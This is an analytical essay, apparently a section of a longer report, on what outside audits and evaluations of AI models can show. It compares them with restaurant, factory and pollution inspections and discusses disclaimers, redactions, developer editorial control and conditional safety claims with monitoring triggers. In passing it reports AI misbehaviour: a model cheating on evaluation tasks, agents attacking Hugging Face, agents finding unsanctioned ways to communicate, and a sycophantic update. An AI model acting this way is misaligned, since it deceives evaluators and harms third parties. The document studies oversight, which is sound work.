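Studies disagree on whether restaurant inspection scores predict outbreaks of foodborne illness. *Results of routine restaurant inspections can predict outbreaks of foodborne illness* (Irwin, Ballard and colleagues, 1989) compared 28 restaurants around Seattle that had had outbreaks with 56 that had not. The restaurants with outbreaks had scored an average of 83.8 out of 100 at inspection, compared with 90.9 for the others. Restaurants with poor scores had about five times the risk of an outbreak, and those that failed to keep food at safe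 temperatures had about ten times the risk. But *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) used 167,574 inspections in Tennessee and found no difference in average score between restaurants with and without outbreaks. The average score given also ranged from 69 to 92 depending on the inspector.

These results may differ because a total score combines violations that make people ill with others that don't, and also reflects how strict the inspector is. The temperature finding is more informative because it identifies a direct cause of food poisoning. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a finding that nobody had checked whether its test environments were cut off from the internet. In July 2026, that finding would have been more useful than an overall grade.

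*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared hospitals accredited by private organisations with hospitals inspected by state agencies, using data on about 4.2 million older patients at 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Among surgical patients, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. This is evidence that private accreditation makes little difference compared with state inspection. Because every hospital in the study had been inspected, the results do not show whether inspection itself is useful.

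The best evidence that inspections prevent harm comes from workplaces that regulators choose at random, because researchers can compare them with similar workplaces that nobody inspected. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 matched controls. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The inspectors could fine employers and order them to correct violations. Outside evaluators of AI models generally cannot do either, so even a report that accurately predicts accidents might not prevent them if nobody corrects the problems it identifies.

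### The Ali Enterprises factory

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions published by the American nonprofit Social Accountability International. The Italian company RINA issued the certificate but had subcontracted the inspection to a Pakistani firm.

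SA8000 covers nine areas, including child labour, forced labour, working hours, pay, and health and safety, so the inspectors had to consider far more than whether people could escape from a fire. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows. The certificate stated that the factory met the standard as a whole, and a buyer abroad couldn't tell from it how many exits the inspectors had seen or whether they had tried the doors.

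The main court cases did not establish whether the inspection was adequate. In 2019 a court in Dortmund dismissed a claim by a survivor and three bereaved relatives against KiK, the German retailer that was the factory's main customer. The claim was filed too late under Pakistani law, so the court did not decide whether KiK was responsible for the factory's safety. In 2020 an anti-terrorism court in Karachi convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately.

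The health and safety part of the certificate covered whether workers could escape a fire, whatever its cause, though nobody could expect a certificate of working conditions to predict arson. Someone could have locked a door at any time, but the bars on the windows were probably already there when RINA issued the certificate three weeks before the fire. The certificate is therefore more likely to have been wrong when it was issued than to have gone out of date.

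Two of the weaknesses in this case also apply to AI. A broad favourable verdict can hide a poor check of the one thing that later matters. It can also be unclear which organisation is responsible for what. In Anthropic's evaluations, a misunderstanding between the company and its partner left the models with internet access that neither knew about.

AI systems change quickly, which makes such failures harder to investigate. A factory usually changes little in the three weeks after an inspection, but a developer can replace a model in that time. Investigators then have to find out whether the assessors missed a fault or it appeared later. They could do this for OpenAI because the records of agents' messages went back to May. Factory inspectors also know from long experience that locked exits kill people, while an AI assessor in early 2026 had no comparable record of what happens when hundreds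 of agents find a way to communicate.

### Do paid auditors go easy on their clients?

The factory case also raises the question of who chooses and pays the inspector. Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a market in AI auditors would favour speed and low cost over safety. He is criticising a proposal by Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, for the government to set outcome-based safety standards and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers could choose to be certified by one of these organisations in return for some protection from liability. A verifier could lose its licence if its clients fell short of the standards.

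Scholl compares these verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If one agency refused to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that stayed strict would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for generous ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. In 2011, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. This percentage accounts for the ratings that held up, which a list of notorious mistakes would omit.

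Scholl also doubts that customers would correct the problem. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because a fire could destroy their property. But a company buying an AI system might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from a failure could fall on other people.

Freedman argues that independent verifiers could separate technical facts from political decisions, and that competition between them would improve the science of measuring safety. Scholl replies that the evidence for vaccine safety has not kept vaccines out of politics. This is a fair objection to Freedman's first claim, but good measurements are worth having even when people argue about them. Scholl's stronger argument is that if developers can choose their verifier, verifiers may compete to be quick and cheap instead of accurate.

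The hospital study is a partial counterexample. American hospitals choose and pay their private accreditors, yet patients in those hospitals did no worse than patients in hospitals inspected by the state. But every hospital has a measurable number of deaths, so an accreditor that approved dangerous hospitals would risk exposure. A verifier of AI systems could approve dangerous models for years before anything revealed the mistake, so its position is more like a rating agency's.

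An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows that changing who picks and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants. Under the existing system, plants hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

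Scholl considers random assignment but objects that it would remove the competition meant to make verifiers innovate. This is a serious problem for Freedman's proposal, but less so for independent verification in general, because research on better tests doesn't have to depend on fees from developers. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It does not take payment from developers for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models.

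An assessor who refuses payment may still have reasons to be lenient. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack could cover, and the agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this worry affected judgement calls they made in drafting, editing and redacting their report. They stood by their conclusions. A developer that can refuse access next time has some influence over even an unpaid assessor. Assigning assessors at random would help only if the developer also had to let them in.

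Scholl concludes that Freedman's approach "will never be a sensible approach" if safety is the main goal. He is right to distrust verifiers whom developers can choose and replace, but he doesn't set out an alternative. Without outside verification, the public would have only the developers' own assessments, which have weaknesses that outsiders can expose. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, lists gaps in Anthropic's February argument.

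The Gujarat reforms would be harder to apply to AI in one respect. In Gujarat, a second team could return to a factory chimney and repeat a measurement, but a team checking an AI verifier's work would need the same version of the model, with the same tools and safeguards. The developer may have replaced all of them by the time the team arrives.

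## How should the disclaimers in a report be written and read?

A disclaimer is a statement in a report that limits what the report claims, for whom, or on what evidence. If the Ali Enterprises certificate had included the statement "we did not check whether the exits were unlocked during working hours", a foreign buyer would have known what to ask next. A useful disclaimer prevents readers from drawing a particular conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, without casting doubt on the conclusions it does support.

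### Eight limits and the conclusions they block

The table gives a real example of each common kind of disclaimer. ISAE 3402 is the accounting standard for Type 1 and Type 2 reports.

| Limit | Example | Conclusion it blocks | What would remove the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-of date | METR, on Anthropic: "catastrophic risks from July 15th models were low" | Anthropic's current models pose little risk. | An assessment of the newer models |
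| Scope | METR, on Claude Opus 5.5: "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" | Anthropic is following its own safety policy. | A test against the threshold in question |
| Unverified information | METR, on GPT-5.6 Sol: "other benchmark scores shared with us by OpenAI" | METR measured everything its conclusion depends on. | The same benchmarks, run by METR |
| Limited access or time | METR, on Claude Opus 5.5: "API access granted over a period of 10 business days" | A longer or deeper test would have given the same result. | More time and better tools that fail to raise the scores |
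| No projection | ISAE 3402's model report: controls "may become inadequate or fail" | The controls will work next year. | Nothing available on the report's date, only later checks |
| No endorsement | METR, on GPT-5.6 Sol: "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight" | METR is answerable to the public for OpenAI's safety. | A formal role, with a guaranteed right to publish |
| Redaction | METR, on research speed: "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" | Readers can check the reasoning for themselves. | Publication, or a second team that sees the full evidence |
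| Intended readers | thezvi, on Goodfire: "The primary audience for their assessments are internal OpenAI researchers" | The findings answer an outsider's questions. | A version that gives outsiders the missing context |

Assessors could remove some of these limits by doing more work. Northfield's assessors could have tested Plover's handling of payments in March if someone had connected it to a payment system. But they could not have learned in March what the June update would do, however much work they did.

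Important limits often appear outside the part of a report that lists limitations, so a reader who skips to the caveats would miss them. For example, METR mentions benchmark scores from OpenAI in the middle of the sentence explaining why it thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR also described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk improvement "with no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives", a finding that depended partly on OpenAI's own answers.

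### What accountants write

Accountants have standard wording for many of these limits. ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance work other than financial audits and reviews, has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives a positive opinion that a statement is correct in all important respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. The practitioner must also, for limited assurance, summarise the work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

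An AI evaluator who writes "we found no evidence of sabotage" is using the second form, whether or not they realise it. Unless the evaluator also describes the search, readers can't tell whether it took an afternoon or a year.

ISAE 3402's model report warns against projecting the auditor's findings to future periods. It also states that controls may not catch every error even in the period the auditor tested. American auditors include a similar warning about the future in SOC 2 reports, which cover a service company's security and related controls. They give the same two reasons as the PCAOB's standard: conditions may change, or people may follow the procedures less closely.

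Both reasons apply to Plover. The June update changed the conditions, and by October Northfield's engineers were following the rule about flagged actions less well. The auditor gives the warning even when every test went perfectly, because a record that ends on 31 March contains no information about a decision the company makes in June. The warning also keeps the auditor from appearing to guarantee the conduct of a company it doesn't run.

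Past performance is still evidence of future performance, even when a report carries a disclaimer. A customer can reasonably expect a company whose controls have worked for ten years to do better next year than one whose controls failed last month. But this is the customer's own inference, and it requires a judgement about the company's stability that the auditor has not made.

Accountants also restrict who should rely on these reports. A report under ISAE 3402 is for the service company's customers and their auditors, and a SOC 2 report is for named groups who know enough to interpret it. These readers know, for instance, which controls they have to run themselves. AI evaluators usually publish for the general public, so they have to explain what accountants can assume their readers know.

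### A disclaimer of opinion

An auditor who issues a "disclaimer of opinion" declines to give any opinion. Auditors do this when they can't get enough evidence and the possible effects are both material (large enough to matter) and pervasive (not confined to one part of the accounts). If the possible effects are material but confined, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves everything "except for" the affected part. If the auditor has enough evidence and it shows that the accounts are badly wrong, the auditor gives an adverse opinion.

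AI assessors have no agreed labels for these outcomes, so readers can easily confuse them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR had studied Anthropic's argument and was giving a negative finding, not declining to judge it. METR came closer to a disclaimer of opinion on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, when it gave three figures and endorsed none of them. But it still gave an opinion on the wider question of whether the model could fully automate AI research.

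The bank should respond differently to "we tested payments and found a fault", "we tested payments and found no fault" and "we could not test payments" in a report on Plover. After the last, it should either arrange its own test or keep Plover away from payments.

### Reading METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5

METR published its summary on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The title uses the term "predeployment evaluation", which gives the timing of the work without suggesting a verdict.

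The text opens with a note on independence. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version, which also appears in Anthropic's system card for the model. Readers can conclude that METR stands by the final text, but not that METR would have chosen the same words without Anthropic's review.

METR then calls the evaluation "preliminary" and says it addresses whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so. It excludes compliance with Anthropic's policies and the model's alignment from the evaluation's scope. The summary therefore can't show that Opus 5.5 is well aligned, whatever the model's results on METR's tasks.

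The evidence includes results from five tasks. One is a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. These tasks help show whether the model would speed up research, because they measure skills that AI researchers use. They show much less about whether AI had already sped it up, because an assessor needs information from the company to know how quickly its research has been moving.

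As others repeated METR's result, they left out more of its limits. In the system card, Anthropic stayed close to METR's subject, writing that its internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), said only that external evaluators including METR had tested the model before release. The next sentence was about Anthropic's own alignment test, so a hurried reader could easily assume that METR had tested alignment too. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* then reported, in a passage on safety, that outside evaluators like METR had helped to test the model "thoroughly", although METR had called its own work preliminary.

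A reader could fairly say something like: "Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR ran a preliminary evaluation of whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. The evaluation included five tasks over 10 business days. Anthropic says that outside testing was consistent with its view that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling in the pace of that research." It would not be fair to say that METR found the model safe or confirmed that Anthropic complied with its policies.

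Even the fair version needs its date. Six weeks later METR published its finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, then AI alone had raised the pace to about:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times

This is less than a doubling, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's September statement. But at the top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.4. The November estimate also drew on newer, unreleased models. Some of the difference between the two accounts may therefore be due to the new models and some to METR's better access.

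"No sustained doubling" could also have misled people in September, because someone who heard only that might have concluded that the pace had hardly changed. The Opus 5.5 system card already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Rewriting "independently tested and safe"

Suppose Northfield's website describes Plover as "independently tested and safe". The assessors came from outside the company but relied on its incident log, so the testing was not fully independent. They tested the March version, not the one Northfield has sold since June. The wording also implies that the testing showed Plover to be safe, but no test could confirm that because the claim doesn't specify a use, period or level of risk.

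The March evidence supports this instead:

> In the first three weeks of March, outside assessors tested the March version of Plover on 400 tasks, using a sealed network and made-up data. They saw no action that exceeded Plover's permissions. Even if those tasks were typical of real use, this result can't rule out a failure rate of one in 134 tasks. The assessors did not check that Northfield's incident log was complete, and they did not test payments or any later version.

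Northfield's marketing staff would object that nobody will read this on a website. They could shorten it to "Outside assessors saw no unauthorised actions in 400 test tasks on the March version", with a link to the rest. The short version is still reassuring, and it gives the bank a reason to ask which version it would get. Northfield should also say who paid the assessors and whether it could change their report.

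### Who controls the final text?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that the two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person.

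Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

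Anthropic concedes a lot in its reply. A new evaluator may well not know which details would help a competitor, but a right to comment would let Anthropic point them out. A right to approve also lets Anthropic hold back a report whose conclusions it dislikes, and a new firm hoping for more work can't easily object. OpenAI's terms sound better for evaluators, but much depends on who decides whether a redaction is "major". Reuters also saw a contract that let a developer bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

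The companies have a real reason for caution, since the information that reveals a model's risk can also be a trade secret. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in METR's November report in the post carried by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't rule out letting a second outside team check METR's analysis under the same promise of secrecy.

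Assessors can prevent a developer from editing their report by working without its involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations and marks each as a partnership or as having no company involvement. The three with no company involvement were all of Chinese models that METR could examine without the developers' help. No developer could redact those reports, but METR also had no inside account of how the models were trained. Assessors often have to give up some control over the text to get the most important evidence.

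### The August report on the Hugging Face attack

The report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack was a harder case because OpenAI's influence went beyond redacting confidential details. Reuters reported that OpenAI redacted non-public information and that the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. The investigators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

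Critics argued that such a report can't be called independent. OpenAI could redact the text, had limited the investigation to certain dates and questions, and would decide whether to invite the same people after the next incident. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made a similar point about evaluators in general. She told Reuters that they know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

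The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts, though only on their last visit.

METR's admission that it had worried about deterring other developers makes the report more useful, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI's feedback mattered. In June, METR had said that OpenAI's review of its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol led to no changes in "conclusions, takeaways or tone". In August, it could not say the same about tone. Tone and emphasis matter because many people read only the first page, and two reports with the same facts can leave opposite impressions depending on which facts come first. But OpenAI's staff may have pointed out places where the draft was misleading. Readers can't tell whether they did without seeing what changed.

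A short list of the changes would largely solve this. METR did something similar in March, when it published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report with an appendix on the differences between them. A columnist in the Financial Express suggests a further safeguard. Developers could challenge errors, but an independent security expert, rather than the developer, would decide what to withhold. Under this proposal, the report would always record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement.

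### What can a reader infer from silence about redactions?

If a report mentions no redactions, this is reassuring only when the assessors were free to mention them. Some invented numbers illustrate how much that freedom matters.

Suppose outside teams carry out 100 assessments. They find a serious fault in 20, and developers have the finding removed from 10 of those 20 reports. The teams find no serious fault in the other 80, but developers remove harmless trade secrets from 20 of those reports. Of the 90 published reports that mention no serious fault, 10 omit one that the team found.

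If assessors may not disclose redactions, all 90 reports look alike. A reader of any of them should think it 10/90, or about 11%, likely that the developer removed a serious finding. If assessors must disclose redactions, the 90 reports divide into two groups:

- Sixty have no redaction notice, and none of them hides a serious finding.
- Thirty have a notice, and 10 of them, or 33%, hide a serious finding.

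Under the rule, readers therefore have no reason to suspect developers who removed nothing, and more reason to suspect those who removed something. The rule also gives developers a reason to redact less. If assessors can add that the redactions did not affect their conclusions, readers can separate many of the 20 harmless cases from the other 10.

A report should state the assessors' rights even if it has no redactions, because otherwise readers can't tell whether nothing was redacted or the assessors weren't allowed to disclose it. In its two November publications on Anthropic, METR stated that it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

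Describing what was removed from a report also helps. METR's Lucas Sato once listed what had been cut from one: the specific language of METR's assurance checklist, some longer extracts of a model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still have to trust him, but the list tells them that the cuts did not include, for example, a failed safety test.

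*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) recommends scoring a document's quality separately from confidence in its evidence. A redaction can earn partial credit for quality if the document explains what is missing and why, but confidence is low when a claim depends mainly on redacted evidence. METR's November report would score well on quality because METR was open about what it had to leave out, but badly on confidence because outsiders still can't check most of the evidence behind its conclusions.

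### Do readers heed disclaimers?

Accounting researchers have long studied the "expectation gap", the difference between what the public expects from auditors and what auditors actually do. Brenda Porter's *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993) divided the gap in New Zealand into three parts. She attributed 34% to unreasonable expectations, such as wanting auditors to guarantee that accounts are perfectly accurate. Another 50% came from duties the public could reasonably expect but professional standards did not require. The remaining 16% came from a belief that auditors did their existing duties badly.

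On this account, clearer disclaimers could close at most about a third of the gap, because they can only correct unreasonable expectations. People who reasonably expect to learn whether a developer keeps its safety promises will be better informed by a clear statement that nobody has checked, but they will still be dissatisfied.

Explanations may not correct even the unreasonable expectations. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Gold, Gronewold and Pott, 2012) reports an experiment with German auditors, financial analysts and students. Some participants read a standard audit report that explained what auditors and managers are each responsible for, and others read only the auditor's opinion. The explanations did not narrow the gap between auditors' and readers' beliefs about the auditor's responsibilities. However, an earlier Australian study by Monroe and Woodliff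 (1994) found that longer wording did change readers' beliefs and reduced some of the differences.

The German result may be partly due to familiarity. Audit reports contain nearly the same explanations every year, so an analyst has little reason to read those explanations closely. Reports on AI models vary much more, and their readers have fewer established habits. But many people will know these reports only through a company's announcement or a news article, and won't see the disclaimers.

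Business Today's article left out the limits METR had stated, but eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* kept them. It put the dependence on scoring rules in the headline and gave both the 11.3-hour figure and the one above 270 hours. One likely reason is that METR gave its doubt as numbers next to the result, which made it hard for a journalist to report the result alone. In the Opus 5.5 summary, the limits were separate sentences about what METR had not done, which are easy to drop. Two articles are too few to establish a rule, but it seems sound for writers to put doubts in numbers beside the result.

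### Too vague and too many

Some people complain that disclaimers are boilerplate that protects the author and tells readers nothing. Others complain that heavy qualification obscures real findings.

The first complaint is mostly fair. A warning that "AI systems may behave unpredictably" is equally true of the safest and the most dangerous model on the market, so it can't help anyone choose between them. But standard wording does make departures from it easy to notice. An experienced reader of company accounts spots "except for" immediately because most audit opinions don't contain it. AI assessors have no shared wording yet, so their general warnings are as uninformative as boilerplate but don't help readers notice when an assessor has an unusual concern.

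Readers can fairly complain about a report's qualifications when they outnumber the findings or when the report gives them all equal weight. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to overlook in METR's June summary because it read like a caveat about the time horizon. A report can also put a major limit where few people will see it. In the same summary, METR explained in a footnote that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

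Caveats should be ranked by how much they could change the report's conclusions. A limit that could reverse the main conclusion belongs in the same sentence as that conclusion or the next one. A limit that could only shift a figure slightly can go in an appendix, and one that affects no identifiable conclusion should probably come out, unless a law or standard requires it. Ranking is better than shortening every list, which would leave the caveats more general because the specific ones are usually the longest. Lawyers may resist removing any warning, since leaving out a necessary one might cost their client a lot of money. They could keep their general warnings at the end, as long as the assessors don't rely on them to inform readers.

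### A checklist for auditors

- Put the version and the testing dates in the same sentence as the main finding.
- For each limit, name the conclusion that a reader might otherwise draw.
- Identify information from the developer wherever you use it, and say whether you checked it.
- When you report finding nothing, say how hard you looked and what failure rate or level of ability you can't rule out.
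- If you couldn't answer a question that you set out to answer, say so where readers would look for the answer.
- Disclose who paid, who provided access, and who could edit, redact or approve the text.
- State whether you were free to disclose redactions, even if there were none. If there were some, describe what kind of material is missing and which conclusions depend on it.
- List any changes to conclusions, emphasis or tone that followed the developer's comments.
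- Describe serious faults as findings, even if you came across them while measuring something else.
- Write a one-sentence summary with the most important limit inside it, and ask the developer to use that sentence in its publicity.

### A checklist for readers

- Compare the version, tools and safeguards in the report with the ones you would be using.
- Write down the question that the assessors tried to answer. If yours is different, a good result may tell you nothing.
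- Separate what the assessors saw for themselves from what the developer told them.
- Read the main text for limits as well as the section on limitations, and read the footnotes about independence.
- Don't treat a missing test as a bad result. "We did not assess alignment" is no evidence of misalignment.
- Find out whether the assessors could disclose redactions before you draw any comfort from their silence.
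- When a company or newspaper summarises a report, check the original for words like "preliminary" that the summary has dropped.
- If you repeat a finding, include its date and its most important limit.

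## What would let an assessment support a claim about later safety?

The bank would learn from an honest report on Plover which version the assessors tested and what they left out, but not whether to keep using Plover in October. To decide that, it needs a claim that Plover will remain safe as long as stated conditions hold, and someone to check that they still do.

To support a claim about later safety, assessors have to state the conditions under which their finding holds and name who monitors each one. They also have to set an expiry date and define triggers, which are measurable events that would cause the finding to be withdrawn before that date. Brundage and colleagues call a similar arrangement "live certification". Aviation regulators already work this way, requiring an approved organisation to apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

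### A conditional claim about Plover

Suppose the assessors had gone back to Plover in April. They installed the March version at the bank, connected it to a copy of the payment system and gave it 3,000 of the bank's ordinary tasks. It never tried to exceed its permissions. By the zero-failure formula, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 1,000. The assessors could then write:

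> From 1 May to 31 October, the March version of Plover will try to exceed its permissions in fewer than one in 1,000 of the bank's tasks and will make no payment without a person's approval. We withdraw this claim if any of the triggers below occurs.

| Condition | Who watches it, and how | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The bank runs the version that the assessors tested. | The bank's software compares the model's files with the tested ones every night. | Any difference |
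| Plover has only the tools and permissions it had in April. | The bank's IT staff get an automatic daily list of changes. | Any new tool or wider permission |
| A person approves every payment. | The bank's internal auditors match payments to approvals every week. | One payment without an approval |
| Attempts to exceed permissions stay rare. | The bank's security team counts blocked attempts every week. | Six or more in a week of 2,000 tasks |
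| The bank's tasks resemble the test tasks. | The bank's risk team sorts 100 random tasks every month. | More than five of a kind the assessors did not test |
| Northfield's engineers read flagged actions within a day. | Northfield sends the assessors the timestamps every week. | More than 10% late for two weeks running |
| Nobody has found a way past Plover's safeguards. | The assessors follow published research and incident reports. | One credible report of a successful attack |

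The bank does most of the monitoring because it would bear the losses and so has little reason to overlook a trigger. Northfield has more reason to play down its late reviews, so it sends timestamps rather than a summary, and the assessors count any week with no data as late.

The limit of six blocked attempts a week is a compromise between false alarms and delay. If Plover's true rate is one in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, the bank should expect two a week. Chance alone would produce six or more in about 1.7% of weeks, or roughly one false alarm every 60 weeks. If something raised the rate to five in 1,000, the bank would have a 93% chance of reaching the limit in the first week. But if the rate only doubled, the bank would wait nearly five weeks on average. A limit of four would cut that wait to under two weeks but would cause a false alarm about every seven weeks.

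An expiry date is useful even when people are watching every listed condition, because the list is probably incomplete. If there is a 2% chance each month of an important change that nobody thought to list, the chance of at least one such change is 11% over six months and 22% over a year.

The bank should also decide in advance what it will do when a trigger fires. It might stop Plover from handling payments the same day but let it keep writing reports. When Northfield shipped its June update, the bank would have had to keep the March version or pay for new tests.

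Watching the conditions strengthens only part of the argument. Of the five statements that the bank had to accept in March, it supports two: that the system would stay the same and that Northfield would keep up its practices. If those two have a probability of 0.98 each whenever no trigger has fired, and the others stay at 0.9, the probability that all five hold rises from 0.59 to:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.70

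The other three statements concern the quality of the original evidence, so later monitoring cannot fix problems such as an incident log that was incomplete in March.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how good the original evidence is. A level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The cost estimates in the table are rough.

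| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What auditors take on trust | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem. |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data, incident records, safety arguments, interviews across several teams | The areas they sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them. | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure. |
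| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models, all relevant staff and records, continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent. | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the computer hardware itself, inspections at short notice | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks. | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction, even if it is trying to cheat. |

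In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 "the peak of current practices" and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. With enough investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they marked both dates as uncertain. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

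Audits have moved closer to AAL-2 since January. METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic and Apollo's four months at OpenAI both involve longer and deeper access than AAL-1 normally does. But AAL-2 also calls for a broader review of how the company works. METR studied the speed of research, and Apollo is assessing four agreed claims.

Findings at AAL-1 have a "short half-life", as Brundage and colleagues put it, and support few conclusions about the company as a whole. At AAL-2, auditors also confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. AAL-3 is the first level at which certificates lapse automatically when something important changes. A customer that controls its own copy of the model can manage with less than AAL-3. The bank could maintain its conditional claim about Plover with evidence from a few weeks of tests, because it can watch its own servers. A similar claim about everything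 Northfield does would need something close to AAL-3.

### Periodic, event-triggered and continuous checks

Because some things change faster than others, Brundage and colleagues recommend three kinds of check. Auditors would review governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor a model's behaviour and configuration. The three kinds of check would have performed differently on three changes from 2025 and 2026.

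| Change | Annual review on a random date | Review triggered by a change | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, in use for about five days | About a 1% chance of falling within those days | In time, if the reviewers tested for sycophancy | Probably within a day, if the software measured sycophancy |
| The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers | About a 92% chance of falling within the gap, on average five and a half months after it began | No review, because nobody knew that anything was wrong | Within a day, if software sent a known dangerous request by every route each day |
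| Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge | Certain to find it, on average six months late | At once, because Anthropic announced it | Never, if the software watched only the models |

Periodic reviews detect lasting changes late and usually miss brief ones. METR carried out company risk assessments in February and March 2026 and again from August to October, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the two rounds. Event-triggered reviews can happen before any harm, but only if someone recognises and reports the event. Continuous monitoring detects changes fastest when software can measure them, though it produces false alarms and needs permanent access.

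The cost of a review depends largely on its subject. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of models as the most expensive and disruptive, since they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Audits of governance are the cheapest and least disruptive, and they need repeating less often because governance tends to change slowly. Model audits need repeating most often, but their expense and disruption make them the ones companies will most want to avoid.

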